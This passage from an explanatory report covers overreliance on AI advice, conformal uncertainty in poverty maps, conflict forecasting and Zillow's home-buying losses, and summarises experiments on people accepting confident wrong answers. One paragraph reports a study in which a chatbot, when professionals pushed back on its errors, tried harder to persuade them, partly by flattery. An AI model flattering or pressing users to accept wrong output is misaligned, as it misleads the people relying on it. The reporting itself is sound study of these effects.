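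The guarantee comes from ranking the new neighbourhood's error together with the other 19. If nothing sets the new neighbourhood apart, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The chance that it is among the 18 smallest, and therefore within the margin, is 18/20, or 90%. This holds however accurate the model is, but a less accurate model needs a wider margin.

Pettersson and colleagues used a more flexible version, in which the model first predicts a range for each place, wider for some than for others, and past errors are then used to adjust all the ranges. They trained the model on satellite images of about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. It explained 75% of the variation in wealth, as much as almost any earlier model. Yet the median 90% range was 28.7 points wide. A range that wide, centred on the average, runs from homes with basic floors and few possessions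 to homes with televisions and refrigerators, and covers about 40% of all the neighbourhoods. Other maps of similar accuracy probably have errors just as large, whether or not they show them.

The width of an estimate's range matters most near a cutoff for aid. Pettersson and colleagues set a poverty line at 20 points and classified a neighbourhood only if its whole range lay on one side. Their own method, conformalized thresholding, calculates one correction from neighbourhoods known to be below the line and another from those known to be above it, so that each kind of mistake, placing a neighbourhood above the line when it is below or the reverse, stays at or below 5%.

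| Method | Poor neighbourhoods classified as above the line | Others classified as below it | Neighbourhoods classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Model's own range | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| Standard conformal range | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Conformalized thresholding | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

Using a map with single values would have denied aid to a fifth of the poor neighbourhoods. The model's ranges were fairly reliable even before any correction. But the neighbourhoods came from the same surveys and years as the training data, so this shows good calibration only under familiar conditions.

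Survey teams can visit the remaining 31% of neighbourhoods. Pettersson and colleagues simulated an aid programme in 17 countries that surveyed only the uncertain neighbourhoods and gave or withheld aid elsewhere without a survey. It delivered more money to each eligible neighbourhood than surveying everywhere or giving to everyone. However, the comparison with surveying everywhere favours the simulated programme, because they set the budget equal to the cost of surveying every neighbourhood once, so surveying everywhere would leave no money for aid.

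### When the guarantee lapses

The counting argument fails if something sets the new neighbourhood apart. Suppose an economic collapse takes 10 points off every neighbourhood's wealth but leaves the satellite images unchanged. The map would still show ranges of the same width, labelled 90%. But if errors used to follow a normal distribution around zero, the 14-point margin that once covered 90% of neighbourhoods would now cover about 68%, or about 24% if the loss were 20 points.

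A new survey after the collapse would restore the guarantee. With the 10-point loss, the margin would grow to about 21 points, and users could see that the map had become less informative. Pettersson and colleagues recommend a small, recent survey in each region where a programme operates, repeated as conditions change. As with synthetic polls, the correction requires new data from people living under the new conditions.

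Even under stable conditions, the guarantee holds only on average, so the ranges can be too narrow for towns if those for villages are wide enough to make up for it. Calibrating each group separately can fix this if each has enough surveyed cases.

These evaluations offer little evidence on whether poverty maps can detect a shock. Pettersson and colleagues tested their model on places outside its training data, which doesn't show whether it can detect that a place has become poorer. The Sri Lankan study combined a 2012 census with phone and satellite data from 2013, so it estimates poverty at roughly one point in time.

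One detail in the ten-country study suggests that such maps may be slow to reflect change. Its satellite images all came from 2019 and its surveys from 2010 to 2019, yet Aiken and colleagues saw no clear sign that a longer gap made the predictions worse. If images taken years later predict wealth about as well, the maps must mostly be picking up lasting differences between places. They are therefore useful for finding chronically poor areas, but may be poor at finding families who lost their income last month, because their houses and roads look the same from above. Ten countries are too few to settle the matter, and phone records, which track daily behaviour, might reflect change faster.

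### Wars that continue and wars that begin

Conflict is also harder to forecast when conditions change. Countries at war tend to stay at war, so last year's violence predicts this year's very well. Predicting a first outbreak in a peaceful country is much harder, and the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call this the hard problem of conflict prediction.

A made-up example shows how much this can affect a model's score. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries had violence last year. This year, 90% of them have it again, and 2% of the 80 peaceful countries have a first outbreak. A rule that predicts no change is right about 96% of the time. Another common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen country with violence this year had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen country without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. The no-change rule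 scores 0.95 over all 100 countries but only 0.5 among the 80 peaceful ones, because it gives them all the same risk.

To find earlier signs of conflict, Mueller and Rauh sort millions of newspaper articles into topics and use the mix of topics about each country to predict its risk. But even a good signal produces many false alarms when outbreaks of conflict are rare. If a model caught 75% of outbreaks in the example and flagged 20% of the countries that stayed peaceful, only about 7% of its warnings would be correct. Acting on those warnings could still make sense if prevention costs much less than a war.

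ViEWS, a conflict forecasting project based in Sweden and Norway, has designed public challenges to address these difficulties. In the first, teams predicted the change in the number of deaths instead of the number itself, which removed the easy credit for predicting that a war would continue. In a later one, teams predicted a probability distribution over the number of deaths, so they could assign a small probability to a very large war.

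### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, a US property website known for its automatic price estimates, acted on its own estimates and lost money when they were wrong. In 2018, it began buying homes directly from their owners to renovate and resell some months later, so it had to predict prices several months ahead. In early 2021, it started using the estimate on its website as its opening offer for some homes. That November, it announced that it would close the home-buying business. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million for a single quarter and planned to cut about 25% of its staff.

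Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting. He said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected, with large errors in both directions. The timing fits this explanation, because prices rose unusually fast in the first half of 2021 and more slowly afterwards. Zillow would have overpaid if its model projected that the fast growth would continue, as some language models did for measles outbreaks that had already peaked.

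Press reports at the time put more weight on business decisions. According to these reports, managers raised offers to buy more homes and catch up with Opendoor, a larger rival. Zillow also lacked workers to renovate the homes, so it held them for longer and was more exposed to a change in the market. Opendoor kept buying through the same months, which suggests that the market alone did not force Zillow out. But this is weak evidence that Opendoor had better forecasts, because Opendoor also made heavy losses in 2022.

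A buyer like Zillow can lose money even when its model is right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose the estimates follow a normal distribution around each home's true value, with a standard deviation of 5%, and owners sell only when the offer is above that value. The buyer then overpays by an average of 4%, or $16,000 on a $400,000 home. Checking the model's accuracy on all homes would not detect this, because the company buys only the homes it has overvalued.

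Outsiders can't divide the $304 million among these causes. Errors that happen to be profitable also attract less attention. Earlier in 2021, prices had risen faster than Zillow forecast, and the company had earned more than it expected on the homes it sold. The write-down shows that Zillow paid too much for many homes, but not whether the managers who approved the purchases believed the forecasts, overrode them or knowingly took a risk to grow.

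## Experiments on people given confident wrong answers

Zillow's write-down can't show whether its managers believed the forecasts they acted on. Experiments come closer to answering such questions because researchers know which advice is wrong, randomly choose who receives it, and record how each person responds.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the pet that Asenath keeps in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. They could leave a question blank or write "I don't know". Some people, chosen at random, had access to answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun. The researchers had picked details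 that hardly appear in online text, and the model got nearly all of them wrong. Asenath's pet is a cat, but the model's answers were a monkey, a falcon and a dove.

In the first experiment, people with access to the model could send it any question. They answered "I don't know" to 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people without access. The tool failed on about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used stored answers, drawn at random from three that the model had given earlier. The share of "I don't know" answers in that experiment was 3% with AI and 44% without it.

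Access to AI also led people to give fewer right answers. The table shows the results of the fourth experiment, in which some people earned money for accuracy. The wrong answers are what is left after subtracting the other two columns from the total.

| Group | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 27.8% | 31.7% | 40.5% |
| AI, no payment | 10.5% | 1.7% | 87.8% |
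| No AI, payment | 26.9% | 40.7% | 32.4% |
| AI, payment | 16.0% | 7.8% | 76.2% |

Without payment, access to AI led people to give 30 fewer "I don't know" replies, 17 fewer right answers and 47 more wrong answers per 100 questions. In the last three experiments combined, accuracy without payment was 27.5% for people without AI and 9.2% for people with it.

Even the 9.2% may reflect little of people's own knowledge. Two of the 18 stored answers overlapped with answers the researchers accepted as right. One described a turtle as green, and the other described the football uniform as white with dark blue trim, when "white" alone was acceptable. Someone who copied every stored answer would have scored about 6% on average, or 11% if the uniform answer also counted. The unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 10.5%.

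In the third experiment, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, average confidence was 30 and accuracy was 28%. With AI, confidence was 76 and accuracy was 10%. If the ratings are read as percentages, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 2 points in the first case and 66 points in the second.

The advice affected people even when they did not ask for it. In the fifth experiment, an AI answer appeared automatically beside each question, much as search engines now show AI summaries. "I don't know" made up 35% of people's responses without these answers and 1% with them.

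### What payment changed

In the last three experiments, half the people earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know". Answering therefore raised their expected earnings only when their chance of being right was above 50%. The same threshold applies when language models are graded with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments supported the second prediction. When people with AI read about the payment only once, at the start, it hardly affected how often they said "I don't know". When they saw a reminder with every question, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from about 1% or 2% to 7% or 8%. In the fourth experiment, the share rose by a similar amount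 among people without AI, though from a much higher level.

Payment raised accuracy among people with AI in all three experiments, by 5 to 7 percentage points. One reason is that they consulted the AI less. In the fourth experiment, people consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions with payment and 5.3 without. In the fifth, they could not avoid seeing the advice, but payment still raised accuracy from 7% to 14%, so some people must have rejected the AI's answer. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere.

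Paid participants with AI still did badly under the payment rule. At the stated rates, they lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions in the fourth experiment, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI. Answering "I don't know" every time would have cost nothing. But in the third experiment, paid people with AI rated their confidence at 74 on average, well above the point at which answering seems worthwhile. Payment gives people a reason to act on their doubts, but most of these participants seem to have had few doubts to act on.

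### What the film questions can and cannot show

It is usually hard to distinguish following an AI's advice from following good advice. On the film questions, though, the AI's advice was nearly always wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the fall in "I don't know" replies can't be explained by people sensibly delegating to a reliable tool.

That is true of the tool, but the participants didn't know it was unreliable and never learned which model it was. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often got the same questions right. The only question all three got wrong was which vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Assuming that an AI would know these films was a mistake here, but would often have worked with another model.

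The experiments can't be used to estimate how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary use. That depends on how often the AI is wrong on the questions people ask, and the researchers chose questions to make it fail. Records of real incidents don't show the rate either. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database and found that overreliance accounted for a sustained share of them over the past decade, but people seldom report cases where they caught a wrong answer or used a right one.

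### Wrong advice mixed with right advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested both right and wrong advice. In the first of their three experiments, 359 people attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

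About a third of the participants worked alone. The others could open a chat with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others. It included a short explanation with each answer. People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

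Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. In their experiment, people working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to the AI assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. The last two figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

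The figure of 79.8% is easy to misread, because many of those people would have been wrong anyway. The assistant's wrong answer was the one that intuition suggests, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all puzzles, and people opened the chat on 52.8% of them. If the assistant affected only the people who opened it, the loss was

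14.3 / 0.528 = 27 right answers for every 100 pieces of wrong advice that people read.

For every 100 wrong answers they were given, people followed about 80 but gave only about 27 fewer right answers overall. The second figure is a better estimate of overreliance, although it leaves out mistakes that careful checking would have caught.

The assistant was also worth having on average. With half of its answers wrong, people still got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% alone. If r is the share of puzzles on which the assistant is right, it helps overall when

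71.0r + 31.5(1 − r) > 45.8,

which means when r is above about 36%. At 95%, people would gain 23 points overall while still losing 14 points on the puzzles where the assistant was wrong. A user who looked only at her overall results would have little reason to change her habits. The calculation assumes that people would treat a better assistant the same way, though they might well scrutinise it less after a run of successes.

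People's confidence averaged 77% with the assistant and 65% without it, and it did not fall reliably among those who had received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, people rated each answer separately, and their confidence was about the same after wrong advice as after right advice.

### Who resisted

In the second experiment, 170 of 485 participants opened the chat with the assistant once or never, and their accuracy didn't depend reliably on whether the assistant's answers were right. They trusted AI less than the other participants did and reported enjoying effortful thinking more, but scored about the same on a short intelligence test.

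Among people who read a wrong answer, trust in AI was the clearest sign that they would follow it. In the pooled data from all three experiments, people one standard deviation higher in trust had about 4.4 times the odds of following the wrong answer instead of rejecting it and solving the puzzle. The odds were 54% lower for people one standard deviation higher in enjoyment of thinking, and 63% lower for a similar difference in intelligence. These are correlations, and people who do well on intelligence tests also tend to be better at puzzles like these, so they may have rejected the wrong answer because they knew the right one, not because they were more suspicious of AI.

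People rejected wrong advice more often when they received both payment and feedback. In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often. Shaw and Nave can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same people received both.

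Payment and feedback raised unaided accuracy from 42% to 64%, a larger gain than the rise from 31% to 46% when the assistant was wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 12 points without payment and feedback and by 19 points with them. Each person solved only one puzzle without the assistant, so the difference between 12 and 19 could be chance, but there is no sign that the drop shrank.

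### How much the wording matters

Participants in both sets of experiments saw only confidently worded wrong answers, never hesitant versions. The results therefore can't separate the effect of confident wording from the effect of getting any answer.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included a first-person hedge like the one in the title, people agreed with them less and were right more often themselves. This seems to be because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

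Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with only the opening words of an AI's reply, like "I think it's...". People then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Because they couldn't see the AI's answer, any difference in how often they relied on the replies had to come from the wording.

People relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They relied even more on plain replies such as "The answer is...", which express no degree of confidence. Replies from language models rarely include one unless someone asks.

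The Japanese results show that hedging does not work equally well in every language. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese, probably because hedges are so common in ordinary Japanese that they carry less information. A developer who tested a warning only on English speakers would overestimate how well it protected Japanese speakers.

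Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk of overreliance by multiplying how often people rely on strongly worded answers by how often such answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 66.3% × 11.3% = 7.5% in English and 78.9% × 14.9% = 11.7% in Japanese. For the smallest model, the estimate in Japanese is 55%. These are rough projections, because the reliance rate comes from geography trivia and the error rate from exam questions. The calculation also assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, but readers might notice that some wrong answers look odd.

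### Longer answers and persuasive explanations

Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied how well people judge the accuracy of language models' answers, in online experiments with 301 US participants, according to UC Irvine (2025). People overestimated the answers' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate. The gap between perceived and actual accuracy narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal probability, which suggests that this probability contains useful information about errors that the usual wording leaves out.

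Explanations also vary in how well they reflect what the model did. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes three qualities: whether an explanation is plausible to readers, whether it helps them reach their goal, and whether it is faithful to the way the model reached its answer. An explanation can be readable and persuasive but unfaithful, and may then give people unjustified confidence. The short explanations in Shaw and Nave's puzzles are an extreme case, because a hidden instruction caused the assistant's wrong answers, but the explanations presented those answers as the result of reasoning.

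Outside such experiments, people can also challenge a chatbot's answer, but its reply may not show whether the answer was right. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study of professionals at Boston Consulting Group who tried to expose mistakes in an AI's output. The more they pushed back, the more it tried to persuade them, using flattery among other techniques. Axios adds that chatbots often apologise for an error and then make another.

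### When less reliance is not an improvement

Not all research finds that people defer to AI. Shaw and Nave cite earlier work on "algorithm aversion", in which people used an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, and "algorithm appreciation", in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically give too little weight to advice from others, moving only about a third of the way towards it.

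Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes. The percentages below come from Shaw and Nave's first experiment and cover only puzzles where people opened the chat.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Useful reliance (92.7%) | Underreliance (7.3%) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance, if the person could have done better (79.8%) | Useful rejection (20.2%) |

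A warning that makes people accept less advice lowers their acceptance of both right and wrong answers, moving cases from the left column to the right in both rows. Suppose an assistant is right on 90 of 100 questions, and hedging every answer lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers alike by 20 percentage points. People then accept 6 wrong answers instead of 8, but only 65 right answers instead of 83. If a study reported only the drop in accepted wrong answers, the hedging would look like a success.

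Payment with feedback worked better than the hedge. At the rates from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people would accept about 6 wrong answers instead of 8 on the same 100 questions, and 83 right answers instead of 79. The reduction in accepted wrong answers is nearly the same as with the hedge, but people also accept more of the right ones.

Time pressure may have had the opposite effect. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered how often people followed right advice from 80% to 67%, but lowered how often they followed wrong advice only from 75% to 72%. The difference between these two drops could be due to chance. If it is real, people under time pressure relied on the assistant less, but the advice they stopped following was mostly right.

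Hedging can therefore lead people to reject correct answers if the model hedges at the wrong times. Someone who can't check a hedged answer should reject it only if her own answer is more likely to be right. In Rathi and colleagues' tests in English, the larger Llama model got about 67% of questions right, and its accuracy hardly varied with its wording, so about two-thirds of its hedged answers would be right. Someone who would get 46% right alone, like the people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, would do worse by rejecting them. If she could look up the answer, the hedge would only take up some of her time. Kim and colleagues' results show that hedging can improve decisions overall, though individual hedges may not help.

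### Obscure questions and changed conditions

Most of these studies used obscure or difficult questions with settled answers, such as what pet Asenath has or how much the ball costs. Marcoccia and colleagues see no reason why their result should apply only to films, because they think a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. If they are right, a confident estimate of approval after a political crisis should have the same effect as a confident answer about a film.

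However, someone with a film question can watch the scene instead of relying on the AI, while someone who wants to know public opinion after a crisis may have to wait for a survey. Their own judgement could be as outdated as the model's, or much better if they have followed the news. Unlike the film questions, a question about a recent event also suggests that the model may lack information, which might make a user who knows about knowledge cutoffs more careful.

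Pew's synthetic poll from April 2026 overstated Trump's approval by 12 points, and researchers could have used it for a direct test. At the time, they could have shown one group the poll's figure, a second group the same figure with a note that the model's information was out of date, and a third group no AI figure, then asked everyone to estimate the real one. Comparing the groups' estimates would have shown whether the wrong figure misled people and whether the note helped.

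## Experiments on trust carried from familiar to unfamiliar cases

People often judge an AI system by how it has done so far. Suppose a user starts with no opinion and considers every level of reliability from 0% to 100% equally likely. If she checks n answers and finds s of them right, her best estimate of the chance that the next one is right is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

After 50 right answers out of 50, the estimate is 51/52, or 98%.

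The formula treats all cases as alike. If 1% of cases are unfamiliar to the model, there is a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of her 50 was unfamiliar. She would need 299 cases for a 95% chance of meeting at least one. Because the model got all 50 right, it is more likely that she has met none. If the model gets 95% of familiar cases and 20% of unfamiliar ones right, as in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the chance rises to about 90%.

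Her 98% estimate can be roughly right for the average case and far too high for an unfamiliar one. If she had kept a separate count for unfamiliar cases, her estimate for them would still be (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or 50%, because she has no evidence about them. But she can keep separate counts only if she has some way to tell which cases are unfamiliar.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* tested whether laypeople's trust in a model depends on its stated accuracy on held-out data and on the accuracy they observe themselves. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) note in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* that both can affect trust. But held-out data usually resemble the training data, so stated accuracy is also a poor guide to how the model performs on unfamiliar cases.

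Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people got little feedback on a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them on tasks they felt sure about. These tasks are probably mostly familiar cases, so agreement on them can lead people to trust the model too much on unfamiliar ones.

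### What one answer suggests about another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people extend their trust from one question to another. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

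For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the survey responses, predicted whether people would revise, and scored an AUC of 0.81, where a coin toss scores 0.5. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. BERT's predictions suggest that people revise more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a wrong answer to an easy question about colour made people more likely to revise their expectations for a hard chemistry question, while a right answer probably made no difference.

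Using someone's answer to one question to predict how they will do on another works well when judging people, whose mistakes on easy questions usually predict mistakes on hard ones. It works less well for language models. Llama-2 70B, then a leading open model, correctly answered an economics question about household spending but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of the players' positions in one story about a football match but not in a nearly identical story. In both cases, people who had seen the model answer the first question correctly became more confident that it would answer the second correctly.

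This can make a more capable model worse to use. An example adapted from Vafa and colleagues has 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. One model can do only arithmetic. Its user notices and asks it nothing else, so she gets 100 right answers and no errors. Another model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user assumes it can do all mathematics and asks it all 300 questions, so she gets 200 right answers and 100 errors. If each right answer adds one point and each error subtracts L points, the more capable model scores 200 − 100L, which is less than the other model's 100 whenever L is above 1.

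Vafa and colleagues tested eight models for this effect. Let b be the chance of success that people expect on a question. A right answer adds b to the model's total, and a wrong one adds α(1 − b). The score is the total as a share of the maximum. The user relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so a larger α represents a more cautious user. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score, at 0.569. At 99%, it had the worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, at 0.392.

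At the 99% threshold, α is 99, so the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. The scores imply that people gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of success on those questions. The small difference between the two models could be partly due to chance, since only 500 pairs of questions were sampled, although larger models did tend to score lower. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4's greater ability did not make its errors easier to foresee. One likely reason is that a more capable model gets more of the first questions right, which also raises people's expectations for the questions it will get wrong.

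This test used BERT to estimate what people would expect after seeing a single answer from an unnamed model. Someone who has used one chatbot for a year may know its weaknesses much better, or may trust it more after 50 successes on familiar questions.

### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu and colleagues tested reliance on unfamiliar cases more directly by training their models without part of the data. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) also studied reliance under covariate shift, where only the distribution of inputs changes.

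Two of Liu and colleagues' three tasks used court records. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release in one task, and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in the other. The AI models' training data included only defendants aged at least 25 in one task and 26 in the other, so younger defendants were the unfamiliar cases. In the third task, participants read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options. The training data included only biographies of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were the unfamiliar cases.

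For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 1,296 online participants to six groups of 216. Everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Three groups saw the AI's prediction for each case, and three did not. The table shows the accuracy of people without the AI's help and of the AI alone.

| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
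| Release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Guessing would get half of the defendants right, so the AI was only slightly better than chance on young ones. On short biographies, it did worse than on long ones but still beat people by 8 points, so following its advice was sensible even though the cases were unfamiliar.

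In the court tasks, people agreed with the AI about 10 points less often on unfamiliar cases. In the task on release terms, they also agreed less often with its wrong predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that people seem to recognise that the AI is more likely to be wrong about young defendants. However, the same difference appeared in the group that never saw a prediction and so couldn't have been rejecting the AI's advice. A simpler explanation is that people and the model judge young defendants differently.

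Comparing the groups on the same unfamiliar cases is a better test of reliance. In all three tasks, participants who saw the AI's predictions generally gave its wrong answers more often than those who did not. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, this is direct evidence that people follow wrong advice on unfamiliar cases.

In the court tasks, seeing the AI's predictions made no reliable difference to people's overall accuracy, presumably because they adopted some right answers as well as wrong ones. In the biography tasks, seeing predictions generally raised accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

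Every group did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases. Some groups did slightly better than the AI on young defendants, but the differences could be due to chance. Much of this relative improvement came from the AI doing worse on young defendants than on familiar cases.

Some participants could change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, to see how the AI's prediction changed. In the court tasks, these participants found the AI more useful than participants with fixed explanations did. But they followed its wrong predictions about as often, and in the reoffending task more of them named race and sex among the features that most influenced their decisions.

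These experiments used simple models whose accuracy fell by only 8 to 13 points on unfamiliar cases. A larger fall might be easier for people to notice, but it would also do more damage if they missed it.

### When a system seldom fails

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) and other automation researchers have found that people are worse at noticing a system's failures when those failures are rare.

Less checking can be a reasonable way to save time. Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and always reveals any error, while a missed error wastes an hour. Checking then saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 2/60, or 3.3%. For the user who began with no opinion, the estimated chance of an error after n right answers in a row is 1/(n + 2), which drops below 3.3% after 29 answers. She then stops checking, and so stops learning how accurate the system is, even though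 there is a 75% chance that none of the 29 cases was unfamiliar.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, presents a formal model of a similar trade-off. As an AI becomes more accurate, people have less reason to make an effort, so a person with a better AI can do worse than one with a weaker AI. Dell'Acqua tested this in a field experiment where 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 CVs.

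*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a book passage by Ethan Mollick about an experiment in which recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability. Mollick reports that recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. The experiment varied the AI's general quality, so it is better evidence about how much effort people make than about whether they catch a rare failure.

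An AI's confidence can also reduce people's effort on a single case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But they still gave its predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was. If a model's confidence stays high on unfamiliar cases, it will probably discourage effort where people most need to make it.

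### Warnings, training and feedback

If users can't tell which cases are unfamiliar, the system could flag those cases. DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested this in *Warnings and Endorsements*, in which people adjusted an AI's predictions before submitting their own.

DiSorbo and colleagues found that people adjust an AI's predictions by amounts that are too similar across familiar and unfamiliar cases. For example, if the predictions are 2 units too high on familiar cases and 20 too high on unfamiliar ones, someone who subtracts 11 every time will be off by 9 on every case. In the experiments, participants who faced a mixture of both kinds of case ended up 2.4 to 2.8 times as far from the best possible prediction as those who faced only one kind.

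In a second experiment, a warning that a case had values outside the training data reduced this distance by 35% on average. An endorsement, stating that the values were inside the training data, reduced it by 28%, and both messages together reduced it by 49%. If the two together had worked as well in the first experiment, people with mixed cases would still have been 1.2 to 1.4 times as far off as those with one kind. The messages also helped in a third experiment, where some cases were only just outside the training range.

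This is the most encouraging result for unfamiliar cases, but it depends on a good rule for when to warn. In the census data that Yousefzadeh and Cao examined, a rule that warned about every case outside the convex hull of the training data would have flagged 52% of the test cases, and people would probably have learned to ignore the warnings.

The messages could do harm when conditions change, because a system that checks only inputs would endorse outdated predictions, such as predictions about people's views of Twitter after its sale.

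A system can also show users a confidence score that falls as a case differs more from the training data. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) tested such a score for health applications. In an online study, people trusted predictions with low scores less and were less willing to base a medical decision on them. Whether this helps depends on how well the score identifies wrong predictions.

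A general warning about AI error doesn't require the system to recognise unfamiliar cases. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report three experiments in a medical setting and conclude that such warnings make people less likely to acquire an AI's biases. But a general warning, like hedging every answer, could also lead people to reject correct answers.

Another approach is to show people a system's failures before they start relying on it. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) proposes having users debug an AI system, partly because the system's measured performance may not hold on data unlike its training data. Such debugging exercises can only include failures that somebody has already found, so they cannot cover failures caused by later changes in the world.

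Feedback during use can reveal new failures, as long as people know which cases the failures came from. Suppose a user sees 50 right answers on familiar cases, then five wrong answers on unfamiliar ones. If she counts them together, her estimate of the AI's reliability falls only from 98% to 89% (51/57). If a label lets her count the unfamiliar cases separately, her estimate is 14% (1/7) for those cases and stays at 98% for the familiar ones.

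### A simulation of unchecked use among peers

All these experiments studied people one at a time, but workers can also see how their colleagues use AI. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* simulates this with 400 artificial users. The simulation uses no human data, so its results follow from its assumptions and are not evidence of how real people behave.

At each of 100 steps, every simulated user solves a task alone, accepts an AI answer unchecked, or checks it. The choice depends on the drawbacks of each option and on how good the user thinks the AI is. Checking an answer shows the user how good it was, while accepting it unchecked gives a weaker signal that tends to make the AI seem better than it is.

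Users influence each other through "social proof", which adds s × π to the appeal of using an answer unchecked. Here π is roughly the share of a user's contacts who accepted an answer unchecked at the previous step, and s is the strength of the effect. With a poor AI and hard tasks, raising s from 0 to 0.6 cut the rate of checking from 29% to 0.2%. Overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52 on a measure based on how often users accepted wrong answers unchecked and how wrong those answers were.

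A simplified version shows how unchecked use can sustain itself. Let u be the share of users who accept answers unchecked, c the advantage of being careful, and θ how consistently users choose the better option. The share settles where

u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c))).

With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, there are two stable solutions, at about 7% and 93%, so the same group could end up with almost everyone or almost no one being careful, depending on where it started. In the full simulation, in which users differ from one another, checking declined smoothly as social proof grew stronger, with no sudden jump.

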